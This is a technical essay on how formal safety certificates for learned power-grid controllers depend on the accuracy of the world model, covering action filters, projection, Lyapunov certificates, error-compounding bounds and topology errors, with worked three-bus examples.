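# Why safety guarantees for learned controllers are only as good as the world model behind them: evidence from power grids

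## What a safety guarantee for a grid controller consists of

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than written by engineers. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The result is typically a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell whether it is safe by reading them. Engineers who want to use one where mistakes could do serious harm therefore look for a certificate, which is a checkable proof that the controller meets a specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. Any such proof needs a mathematical description of the environment, called the world model, and shows only that the controller meets the specification in that model.

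Power grids are a good place to ask how much such a fact is worth, because engineers have known the physics for over a century, the limits are plain numbers, and public bodies investigate large failures and publish their findings. The question also matters outside grids, because proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would require proofs of this kind before far more general systems could act.

### The grid and its model

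A grid consists of generators, loads (consumers such as villages and steelworks) and lines that carry power between them. These connect at points called buses inside substations. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated control tasks designed with grid operators, gives every substation two buses, so switches determine which generators, loads and lines are connected to each other there. The overall pattern of connections is the grid's topology.

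Nobody can send power down a chosen line. It divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, and opening a switch in one substation can shift flows many kilometres away. The calculation that predicts the result is the power flow. In its full, AC version each bus i has a voltage magnitude Vᵢ and an angle θᵢ, which is the position of its voltage wave relative to a reference. The active power that enters the network at the bus must then satisfy

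Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle difference between two buses and the coefficients G and B encode the lines' resistances and reactances, together with which lines are in service. A twin equation governs reactive power, which swings back and forth between sources and the fields around equipment. Reactive power does no net work, but it has a strong influence on voltage.

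The equations are nonlinear, so a computer solves them by iteration, which may not converge. Finding the best action subject to them is harder still. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), which trains a controller for power-electronic devices on a local distribution grid, notes that the AC optimisation for those devices is not guaranteed to converge or to finish within a bounded time in real-time use.

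Hence the popularity of the DC version, which despite its name describes an alternating-current grid. It ignores resistance, sets every voltage to its nominal value and replaces the sine of each angle difference with the angle itself. What remains is linear. The flow on a line is

fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ,

with xᵢⱼ the line's reactance, and the flows must balance at every bus. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, a survey of methods for switching lines, write these equations with an on/off variable for each line, so that an optimiser can choose the network along with the generation. The two versions often work as a pair. One of the first practical tools for relieving overloads by switching, which Han and colleagues date to 1996, searched with a linearised DC model and verified with AC power flows.

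A network of three buses connected in a triangle illustrates the calculation and serves as the running example. Every line has reactance 0.1 (in the normalised "per unit" system, with 100 MW as the unit of power). A generator at bus 1 sends 150 MW to a load at bus 3. Bus 2 has neither generation nor load, so all the power it receives from bus 1 continues to bus 3, and f₁₂ equals f₂₃. The angle difference between buses 1 and 3 must be the same along either route, which gives 0.1 × f₁₃ = 0.1 × f₁₂ + 0.1 × f₂₃. The direct line therefore carries 100 MW, twice the 50 MW that flows through bus 2. For any transfer between two buses in this network, two thirds of the power takes the direct line and one third takes the other route.

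Current heats a line, so each line has a thermal limit on the power it can carry for long without damage. If the limit is 110 MW on all three lines, the 150 MW transfer leaves 10 MW to spare on the direct line, and the largest transfer within the limits is 165 MW. Voltages have limits too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) describes experiments with a typical band of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value.

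Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. The triangle would fail this rule at 150 MW because, if the direct line tripped, all 150 MW would pass through bus 2 on lines rated for 110 MW. An operator who applied the rule would cap the transfer at 110 MW. The running example leaves out N-1 to keep the arithmetic short. Its specification is only that no line carries more than 110 MW in the network as it stands.

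In a real control room, network records supply the data that change slowly: which lines exist, their impedances (resistance and reactance together) and their ratings. Telemetry supplies the rest. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this would work with a learned controller. Field devices would send measurements to a central database and energy management system, the controller would receive both live and historical data, and its commands would travel back along the same route.

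Between the raw measurements and any safety check sits the state estimator, software that infers the present state of the grid. Other software has already turned the reported switch positions into a topology. The estimator then looks for the voltages and angles x that minimise

Σₖ (zₖ − hₖ(x))² / σₖ²,

where zₖ is the reading of meter k, σₖ is that meter's expected error and hₖ(x) is the reading that the grid model predicts for state x. The prediction uses the recorded impedances and the reported topology. So the "measured" state that enters a safety check already depends on the model that the check will use, and an error in the model can sit on both sides of the comparison.

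### What a learned controller does on a grid

Switching is the cheapest action a controller can take, and opening a line can, surprisingly, lower the cost of meeting demand. Han and colleagues describe a three-bus network with a 200 MW load and two generators, one costing $50 per megawatt-hour and the other $100. With all lines closed, a 100 MW limit on one line forces each generator to produce half the power. Opening that line lets the cheaper generator supply the whole load over the other two lines, which reduces the cost from $15,000 to $10,000 an hour.

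A grid can have too many possible configurations for any optimiser to search exhaustively in the time an operator has. By the formula that Marchesini and colleagues use, a substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 alternative configurations, and single substations in their larger grids have over 65,000. Han and colleagues cite a total of about 3.9 × 10¹¹ for a standard 14-bus test network. A trained neural network produces an answer almost at once because the heavy computation was done beforehand.

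Other actions are continuous. Redispatch changes the output of conventional generators, and curtailment reduces the output of wind and solar plants. Both cost money because they disrupt existing schedules. A controller can also adjust voltage by choosing voltage set points for generators or the reactive power of inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid.

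Marchesini and colleagues tested learned grid controllers that had no safety guarantee. They measured survival, the fraction of a simulated month for which the controller kept the grid running. On the 14-bus grid, at the easiest setting, a widely used learning algorithm called PPO reached 0.74. Adding a rule that the controller do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its capacity raised this to 0.99. On the three larger grids they report for switching, no method exceeded 0.29.

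The controller in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* did much better, breaking its voltage limits in only 0.05 per cent of test cases, with a largest deviation of 0.004 per unit. But the test set spans only 192 hours of operation, and the result puts no bound on how often the controller would break its limits under other conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* describes an earlier experiment, GridMind, that shows how much conditions matter. The agent had found two sets of generator set points that worked in every scenario, but when the researchers added the loss of single lines, it brought all voltages into the band in only 83.8 per cent of test episodes.

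Penalising violations during training does not guarantee safety either, because a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. Marchesini and colleagues tried a version of PPO that applies an adjustable penalty to each broken constraint, and it produced worse overloads than the unconstrained versions. They suspect that the constrained problem was too hard to optimise.

### Four sources of a guarantee

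Su and colleagues draw a similar line. They class penalty-based methods as able to satisfy only soft constraints, and reserve hard constraints for methods that check or correct actions, or that prove stability. Three of the constructions below come from the second group. The fourth, verification of the neural network itself, developed largely outside power engineering.

An action filter, also called a shield, tests each proposed action in the model before it reaches the grid. Suppose the triangle is carrying 120 MW and the controller proposes a redispatch that would raise the transfer to 150 MW. The filter computes the power flow and finds 100 MW on the direct line and 50 MW on each of the others. These are all below the 110 MW limit, so the filter certifies the action and lets it through. If the controller had proposed 180 MW, the filter would have found 120 MW on the direct line and substituted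 a safe action, such as keeping the transfer at 120 MW.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the design of a shield into deciding what triggers it and finding a backup action that is itself safe. Some shields use rules that engineers compute in advance, while others simulate forward from the current state at each step. The paper also suggests that a controller penalized for every intervention during training may no longer need the shield in operation. But removing the shield would lose the guarantee, because the proof covers the controller and shield together. Only test results would then support the claim that the controller had learned to act safely by itself.

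Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. At each step the software solves

minimise ‖a − â‖² subject to a ∈ A(s),

where â is the proposed action and A(s) is the set of actions that the model classes as safe in state s. For the 180 MW proposal the answer is 165 MW. This wastes less than falling back to 120, and Yu and colleagues found projection to be the most popular safety method in the power-systems work they reviewed. It has an awkward property, though. Whenever a limit forces a correction, the corrected action lands exactly on that limit: at 165 MW the direct line carries 110 MW, with nothing to spare.

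The result also depends on how the software represents A(s). The original "safety layer", a common way of doing projection, treats each constraint as a linear function of the action and assumes that at most one is violated at a time, so it can compute the answer without a search. Su and colleagues point out that both assumptions can fail in complex systems. On a grid, for example, relieving one line often loads another. They also cite a projection method for distribution grids with a guaranteed safety rate of 100 per cent, but that guarantee applies only within the model.

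A stability certificate covers a different risk, that the grid might oscillate or drift away after a disturbance even though its intended operating point is acceptable. The certificate relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists for a region around the operating point, the system returns to that point whenever it starts inside a level set of the function that fits within the region.

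A one-generator caricature shows the idea. Let ω be the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value, m the inertia of the rotating machine, d its natural damping and u(ω) the amount by which a learned controller cuts the power supplied. Then

m dω/dt = −dω − u(ω).

The function W = ½mω² changes at the rate −dω² − ωu(ω), which is negative for every nonzero ω provided that u has the same sign as ω. A designer can build that sign condition into the architecture of a neural network, so that the controller is stable whatever its weights. Su and colleagues describe a primary frequency controller that follows this strategy, with a proof of local stability over a large set of states. They add that a suitable function is hard to find when the dynamics are unknown or many constraints apply together. The simplified model also assumes that u responds the instant ω changes.

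The last construction checks the controller in advance without changing it. Verifying a neural network means bounding its outputs for every input in some region, which testing cannot do because the region contains infinitely many inputs. The simplest method works layer by layer. If each input to a neuron lies in a known range, arithmetic gives a range that must contain the neuron's output, and repeating this through every layer bounds the output of the whole network. Suppose the controller in the triangle reads a demand forecast, and the method shows that for all forecasts between 140 and 160 MW, the controller will order a transfer between 138 and 163 MW. The direct line carries two thirds of the transfer, which is at most just under 109 MW, so it stays below its limit for every forecast in that range.

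Such bounds are usually looser than the truth, so failing to verify a controller does not show that it is unsafe. Exact methods exist, but the computation they need can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) tries to reduce the work of verification by maintaining two forms of the policy, a symbolic one that is easy to verify and a partly neural one that is easier to train.

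### One premise with a proof and one without

These different constructions all yield arguments of the same form. Let π be the policy (including any filter), M the model and φ the specification.

1. Every behaviour that M allows under π, from any permitted starting state, satisfies φ.
2. M covers the real grid: whatever the grid can do under π, M allows.
3. Therefore the real grid under π satisfies φ.

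The argument is valid, but the certificate establishes only premise 1. In the triangle, premise 1 is the calculation that put 100 MW on a line with a limit of 110 MW. Premise 2, which the proof does not establish, includes the claims that there are three lines, that all of them are in service, that each has reactance 0.1 and a true rating of 110 MW, that the transfer is 150 MW, and that the DC equations are close enough.

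Premise 2 cannot be proved mathematically, because a proof relates one mathematical object to another and the grid is a physical system. Engineers can prove that M covers a more detailed model, which is often worth doing, but they must then show that the more detailed model covers the grid. At some point the support has to come from measurement, inspection and experience, which can be very strong and still be wrong about a particular switch at a particular time. Engineers can make premise 2 easier to satisfy by keeping a margin or by proving the result for a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

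People who build safety certificates generally acknowledge that the certificates depend on the model. Fulton and Platzer write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that verification gives high confidence "only if reality matches the verified model", and that even the best models are incomplete. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they call an accurate model an important prerequisite but insufficient in complex and varied environments. Su and colleagues warn that projection, Lyapunov and shielding methods may all permit brief or local violations in deployment if the model is significantly inaccurate. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* warns that users may assume a system is guaranteed safe when they have described its environment or its safety property badly.

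Premise 1 is worth establishing, even though it covers only the model. A neural network can respond bizarrely to a slightly unusual input, and a certificate rules this out for every situation the model describes. Structural engineering also relies on calculations about an idealised bridge, and it is still useful. But the conclusion does not follow from premise 1 alone. How much confidence it deserves depends on how often, and how badly, premise 2, that the model matches the real grid, fails in practice.

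Learned controllers offer almost no evidence on that point, because few of them run anything important. Su and colleagues list public deployments that include gas turbines, building cooling and the boilers of four Chinese coal plants, and they judge that the field has reached only low-risk, small-scale systems. Transmission operators have gone somewhat further with automation in general. NESO, Britain's system operator, counts 13 operators with partly developed and operational tools that support the control room by optimising topology. At Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, an AI tool that went into service between January and May 2025 selects and activates balancing energy fully automatically while staff keep an overview. The company's own account, Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, mentions no proof of safety.

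Searches of news reports and operators' publications up to December 2026 found no public case of a certified learned controller failing on a live grid. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because there have been few opportunities for one to fail. The grid accidents in the following sections involved human operators and conventional software instead. Both relied on the same kind of model, with its records, telemetry and power-flow equations, and an action filter using that model would have inherited its errors.

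## How an error in the model passes through a proof

A wrong model can still lead to a correct conclusion. In the triangle, the filter predicts 100 MW on a line with a limit of 110 MW. If the true flow is 104 MW, the line is still within its limit despite the wrong prediction, but if it is 112 MW, the certificate is false. The size of the error therefore matters only relative to the distance to the limit. For a controller that acts repeatedly, it also matters how errors combine over time and which actions the controller tends to pick.

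### One step

Let p be the true load on a line after some action, p̂ the model's prediction and c the limit. Suppose the prediction is never wrong by more than e, and the filter accepts an action only if p̂ ≤ c − m, where m is the margin. Then

p ≤ p̂ + e ≤ c − m + e,

which is at most c whenever m ≥ e. The real limit holds if the margin is at least as large as the largest possible error. If engineers know nothing about the error except e, no smaller margin will do, because the filter might accept an action with p̂ = c − m and the true load might be p̂ + e, which is above c.

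In the triangle, an error bound of 5 MW means the filter should use a limit of 105 MW instead of 110, which lowers the largest transfer it can certify from 165 to 157.5 MW. If the true limit may also be 3 MW below the recorded one, the margin has to be 8 MW. Only errors in one direction threaten safety, since a model that overestimates load just wastes capacity.

The rule affects projection most, because projection places every corrected action exactly on the limit and leaves no margin. Any underestimate by the model causes an overload. If the model is as likely to predict too low as too high, about half of the corrected actions will overload the line.

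The margin rule needs a bound on the worst error, which ordinary model-fitting does not supply. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that engineers usually fit models to minimise the average prediction error. Such a model describes the system well on average, but the fitting does not limit how far the system can deviate from it.

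### Many steps

A power-flow check covers a single moment. But a battery's charge and the grid's frequency depend on their earlier values, so a filter that protects them has to simulate several steps ahead. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so any error in that state carries into the next prediction.

Suppose the real system moves from state x to f(x) in one step, while the model predicts f̂(x). Both functions include the controller's response. Two assumptions are enough for a bound:

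- From every state, the one-step prediction is wrong by at most e.
- If the model starts from two states a distance D apart, its predictions are at most L × D apart.

Let xₜ be the real state after t steps, x̂ₜ the predicted one and Eₜ the distance between them. The error at the next step has two parts:

Eₜ₊₁ = |f(xₜ) − f̂(x̂ₜ)| ≤ |f(xₜ) − f̂(xₜ)| + |f̂(xₜ) − f̂(x̂ₜ)| ≤ e + L Eₜ.

The model adds a fresh error of at most e and multiplies the old error by at most L. Starting from a correct state, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps it is

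E_T ≤ e (1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1),

or simply Te when L = 1. The table applies the formula to a one-step error of 0.1 per cent.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65% | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.05 | 1.3% | 21% | 261% |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 1 per cent, however many steps ahead the filter predicts. With L = 1.05, a margin of 5 per cent covers the error for 25 steps. Because the dynamics amplify errors in this case, halving the model's one-step error extends this only to 36 steps.

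*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version for random systems under a fixed sequence of actions. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound has the same form and is exact for deterministic linear systems. L can also be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's constant. So it seems enough to show that the model damps errors, which is far easier than showing that the real grid does.

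The bound on the prediction error holds only if the one-step error is at most e from every state. Suppose the model multiplies a deviation by 0.9 at each step while the real grid multiplies it by 1.05. At a deviation of 1 per cent, the two differ by 0.15 percentage points after one step. An engineer who tested the model only there might take e = 0.15 and conclude that the prediction will never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. But the model predicts that the deviation will shrink towards zero, while the real deviation exceeds 11 per cent after 50 steps. The one-step error grows with the deviation, so no single e holds for every state.

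A feedback controller can reduce L. In the one-generator example, if the controller cuts power in proportion to the frequency deviation, so that u(ω) = kω, the difference between two trajectories shrinks at the rate (d + k)/m. If the model overlooks a constant power surplus δ, the frequency settles δ/(d + k) away from the prediction. The same feedback can make the difference grow if it acts after a delay that the model omits.

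Fresh measurements also help, because they restart the prediction. If a filter measures the grid every five minutes and looks only one step ahead, the right-hand columns of the table don't apply to it. But each prediction starts from an estimate of the grid's state, and an initial error E₀ adds LᵀE₀ to the bound. With L = 1.05, an error of 0.5 per cent in the estimated state adds 5.7 percentage points after 50 steps. The state estimator uses the same grid model as the filter, so a wrong model can contribute to both terms.

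### Errors in probabilities

Loads, weather and faults are partly random, so some certificates bound the probability of an event instead of ruling it out. Total variation is the natural measure of model error for these certificates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model gives a line a 1.0 per cent chance of tripping in the next step, the true chance is 1.5 per cent, and the model is otherwise correct, the total variation is 0.005.

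Suppose that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one is at most e. Then the model's probability for any event over T steps is wrong by at most Te. The proof uses a series of hybrid processes, all with the same controller, in which the kth hybrid follows the real grid for k steps and the model for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the model and hybrid T is the real grid. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single step, which changes the probability of any event by at most e, so the T changes add up to at most Te.

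A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year, so under this bound e has to be about 10⁻¹¹ to keep the model's share of the annual risk below one in a million. Observation cannot establish such a small figure directly. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing that e is below 10⁻¹¹ in this way would take almost three million years of five-minute steps, even if the grid were always in the same state.

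The best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) used it to work out how much experience a learning program needs. The lemma is about expected reward, but it also covers the probability of failure if the reward is 1 on first entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. It shows that the error in the expected return over T steps stays below ε if the model's rewards and transition probabilities are all within a tolerance of order (ε/NTG)² of the true values, where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. The tolerance therefore shrinks with the square of the horizon T.

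Later versions are less strict. Many use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 100, so the usual form of the lemma is uninformative for a total variation of e = 0.05 per step, where it bounds the error in the total by 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof in effect counts more probability as misplaced than there is. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − e)ᵀ remains after T steps. Their bound for the same case is 83, and they construct a pair of processes that attains it.

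For events over whole trajectories, the corresponding bound is 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) also proves that this bound is the best possible. Unlike Te, it never exceeds 1, but the two are almost identical when Te is small, so the requirement of 10⁻¹¹ still applies.

The bound is often far too pessimistic, partly because total variation ignores how close two outcomes are. If the model predicts exactly 100 MW and the true flow is always 100.1 MW, the total variation is 1 and the bound is useless, even though a margin of 0.1 MW would cover the error. The bound also sets e to the error at the worst state and action, even if the controller almost never meets them. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states and actions that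 the policy visits in the model. Finally, Te adds up the errors as if they all pushed in the same direction, but many real errors partly cancel.

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accumulating error is probably not the main reason learned models predict badly over long horizons. In general, the best one can hope for is error that grows linearly with the horizon, and many model-free methods do no better. The more likely cause is the size of the one-step error. Because total variation is hard to estimate, developers usually measure this error in some other way.

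The bound is exact for the kind of error that matters most for safety, a failure mode that the model omits entirely. Suppose the model predicts that the grid will stay safe at every step, but in one step out of 100,000 a protective device trips wrongly and brings down the grid. The model is right 99.999 per cent of the time, yet its predicted risk for the year is zero and the true risk is 65 per cent, which is exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. Te therefore greatly exaggerates the danger from scattered small inaccuracies, but it does not exaggerate the danger from a missing failure mode until Te is large enough for more than one failure to be likely in the same year.

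### Why the chosen action is worse than it looks

The bounds so far hold for any action, but a controller searches for the one that the model rates highest. An action can get a high rating because it is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose a controller can choose among 1,000 switching actions, each of which would load a critical line to 101 per cent of its limit. The errors in the model's load predictions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The controller proposes the action with the lowest predicted load. How wrong is the prediction for that action likely to be?

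The answer is the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution. In units of the standard deviation this is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. It is half the expected range, for which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the formula and code. For n = 1,000 the integral comes to 3.24, so the model underestimates the load of the chosen action by about 6.5 points on average. It predicts 94.5 per cent for an action that produces 101. With 65,000 actions, roughly the number of configurations of a single large substation, the average underestimate would be 8.6 points.

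A filter with a margin of 4 points would accept any action predicted to stay at or below 96 per cent. Only 0.6 per cent of these actions would pass if picked at random, but the chosen action passes 99.8 per cent of the time, because one large enough underestimate among the 1,000 is sufficient. An engineer who tested the model on random actions would have found no bias and a typical error of 2 points, and so would have judged the margin generous.

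Average accuracy on test data is therefore the wrong measure. A true worst-case bound e would have been safe, because even the most underestimated action would have an error of at most e. Normally distributed errors have no such bound. The margin needed to cover the underestimate in 99 per cent of cases would be 8.5 points for the most underestimated of 1,000 actions, compared with 4.7 points for an action picked at random.

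These figures assume that all actions have the same true load and that the prediction error varies from one action to another, which makes selection look as bad as possible. If the true loads differ, the best-rated action is more likely to be good. When they are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average underestimate drops to about 2 points. If all predictions share the same error, for instance because a recorded rating is wrong, selection adds nothing to it.

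In the example, the filter uses the controller's own model. If the filter had a separate model with the same accuracy but independent errors, the controller's search would not favour actions that the filter underestimates, and the bad action would pass only 0.6 per cent of the time. Independent errors are hard to get on a grid because both models probably draw on the same network records.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that search for actions in learned world models of simulated navigation and robotics tasks. On one task, which requires steering through a door between two rooms, success in the simulator peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39 per cent after 30, even though the plans kept scoring better in the learned model throughout.

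Tian and colleagues also counted the problems that a planner had solved at some point in its search but had lost by the end. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the losses ranged from 14 to 68 per cent. In the other six they were at most 8 per cent. Restricting the search to actions within the range of the training data cut the losses on the door task from 52 to 37 per cent. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's own scores were not a reliable way to tell the failing plans from the working ones.

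A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests why better prediction alone will not remove the problem. Suppose two models of an environment rank at least some policies differently, and neither makes all policies equally good. Then any sufficiently rich set of policies contains a pair where the first policy is strictly better in one model and the second is strictly better in the other. If one of the models is reality, optimising in the other can lead to a worse policy. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, but the result still holds when the policies are restricted to nearly optimal ones.

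This result shows that such a pair exists, but not that a given controller will find one or that the loss will be large. The same paper proves that large reversals are impossible over short enough horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of 0.01 per step, no reversal can exceed one unit of reward on both sides if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends this limit to 101 steps, only about nine times as far.

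Test data also come from the wrong operating conditions, because engineers collect them under the existing way of running the system, while optimisation leads the controller elsewhere. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma with one term for the model's error on the collected data and another for how far the new policy departs from the old one. A perfect test score shrinks only the first term. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, and the historical data come from randomly assigned treatments. The treatment that the model rates highest still delivers no benefit, because it lies where data are sparse and the model is badly wrong.

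A filter trained inside a learned world model can fail for the same reason. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robot enters a failure region outside the training data, and the model predicts that the robot will jump straight back to a safe state, so the prediction does not trigger the filter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and the filter becomes overconfident and intervenes too late.

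### Wrong models that still support a proof

A safety proof can hold for the real grid even when the model it relies on differs from the grid in many ways. Guarantees can therefore be useful even though every model is wrong and controllers exploit model errors.

The proof requires the model to be a sound over-approximation of the grid, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real grid can show under the policy. The certificate shows that no behaviour the model allows ever enters an unsafe state, so no behaviour of the real grid under the policy does either. This holds even if the model's predictions are inaccurate or the model also allows behaviours that are impossible in reality.

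For a simple "never" property, an even weaker condition is enough. At each time step, the set of outputs the model can reach must contain the set the real system can reach. Lützow and colleagues call this reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes it as both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because, if the grid can reach some output that the model cannot, "this output never occurs" is true in the model but false on the grid.

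Properties that span several steps require more than matching reachable sets. Suppose a rule allows a line to carry more than 105 MW for one step but never for two in a row. In the model, the line carries either 108 MW and then 100, or 100 and then 108. On the real grid, it can also carry 108 MW both times. The reachable set at each step is the same in the model and on the grid, 100 and 108 MW, yet the rule holds in the model and fails on the grid. For such a rule to transfer, the model has to reproduce whole sequences, which Lützow and colleagues call trace conformance.

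Showing that something is possible in an over-approximation does not show that it is possible in the real grid, because the model may contain a way back to safety that the grid lacks. A proof must therefore show that the controller is safe under every behaviour the model allows, not only under a favourable one.

In the triangle, an engineer can turn the DC model into an over-approximation by replacing the exact share of power on the direct line, two thirds, with a range from 0.60 to 0.72. At a transfer of 150 MW, the direct line then carries between 90 and 108 MW. The whole range is below the 110 MW limit, so the action is safe as long as the true share is within the range. The original prediction of 100 MW can be wrong by 8 MW without affecting the proof. This is the margin rule again, with the error bound built into the model. Selecting among actions doesn't weaken the proof either, because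 the range has to cover the worst-predicted action as well as the typical one.

However, widening the model reduces the transfer that can be certified. The largest certified transfer was 165 MW with the exact share, and it drops to 152.8 MW with the range from 0.60 to 0.72. If the share can be anything from 0 to 1, it is 110 MW, the same cap that the N-1 rule imposed. If the model allows any flow on any line at any time, no transfer can be certified, not even zero. That last model is a sound over-approximation of every grid, but it is useless because it also allows every unsafe state.

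Less extreme models can become useless gradually. With a one-step error of 0.1 per cent and L = 1.05, the range of possible states widens by 21 percentage points in each direction after 50 steps. A filter would then have to refuse an action predicted to leave a line at 80 per cent of its limit, even if the true load never passes 81 per cent. Coarse descriptions of the state have a similar effect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that receive only a compressed representation of the state. When a safe and an unsafe state share one representation, the filter cannot tell them apart, so it can avoid the unsafe state only by refusing safe actions too.

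For this reason Lützow and colleagues look for the smallest ranges that still contain every measured behaviour. Those ranges may miss something the system does later, and *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that a finite number of samples allows engineers to check conformance but not to prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability that new behaviour falls outside the model. But the bound applies to new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, and a controller that operates the grid differently changes that distribution.

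A safety proof can still be sound when its model allows behavior that never happens, but its conclusion can be false when the model excludes behavior that does happen. The objection that guarantees are worthless because every model is wrong therefore applies only to the second kind of error. It needs evidence that the real system does things a particular model excludes, or that any model broad enough to include them would be too broad to certify a useful action.

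## When the model has the wrong network: switches, connections and missing lines

For power grids, the clearest evidence of this kind concerns topology. A model with one switch in the wrong position does not include the real network, so any proof that uses the model is about a different grid. Two large blackouts show how this happens in practice, although other factors also contributed to both.

### How a control room works out its network

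Software infers a grid's topology from the positions of circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect lines and equipment inside substations, because no instrument measures topology directly. Remote units in the substations collect breaker positions along with meter readings, and a central computer gathers them at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. A program called a topology processor combines the positions with a stored description of how the equipment is connected, and works out which pieces currently form a single bus and which lines join one bus to another. The state estimator and the power-flow calculation receive only the result.

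The recorded position of a switch or breaker can become wrong at any step between the equipment and the model. A communications link may fail and leave the last reported value in the database, or the breaker may not have been assigned to its line in the software. Neighbouring companies' lines are a particular problem because their status has to come from those companies' control rooms. In 2003, North American operators shared outage information through a common data system that set no deadline for reports. Some line owners reported each change at once, and others updated the system once a day.

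PSERC (2002), a report from a US research consortium of universities and power companies, calls any mismatch between the assumed and true status of a breaker or switch a topology error. In the triangle, suppose the line between buses 2 and 3 is open but the records list it as closed. Bus 2 is now a dead end, so all 150 MW takes the direct line, loading it to 136 per cent of its 110 MW limit. The filter still solves the equations for three closed lines, so its certificate gives 100 MW on the direct line and 50 MW on each of the others, and all three flows are wrong.

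The same thing happens in larger networks. Under the DC equations, opening a line pushes its power onto the remaining paths in fixed proportions. If the model wrongly includes line o, the true flow on any other line k is

fₖ = f̂ₖ + dₖₒ f̂ₒ,

where f̂ₖ and f̂ₒ are the flows that the model computes and dₖₒ is the share of line o's power that moves to line k when o opens. (The formula assumes that the opening does not split the grid in two.) In the triangle the share is 1 for the direct line, which gives 100 + 50 = 150 MW. A stale status can in principle change every flow in a meshed network, but the changes are small if the model puts little power on the missing line.

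The filter might keep a margin of 5 or 8 MW for measurement errors, which is too small for this 50 MW error. To be safe against it, the filter would have to limit the transfer to 110 MW. The N-1 rule gives the same cap because a hidden outage has the same physical effect as a sudden one. A grid that is actually N-1 secure can therefore absorb one unreported outage without breaking a limit, but it is then no longer protected against a second. If the direct line then tripped, bus 3 would lose its supply altogether, while the model would predict that the power would move safely to the route through bus 2.

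### Failing to solve, or solving for the wrong grid

The state estimator should be able to detect the error because the meters measure the real grid, but whether it does depends on where the meters are. Suppose the triangle has meters only at the buses, and they read 150 MW entering at bus 1, nothing at bus 2 and 150 MW leaving at bus 3. A model with three closed lines fits these readings exactly, with 100 MW on the direct line. The estimator converges with zero mismatch at every meter, even though its flow estimate is wrong by 50 MW.

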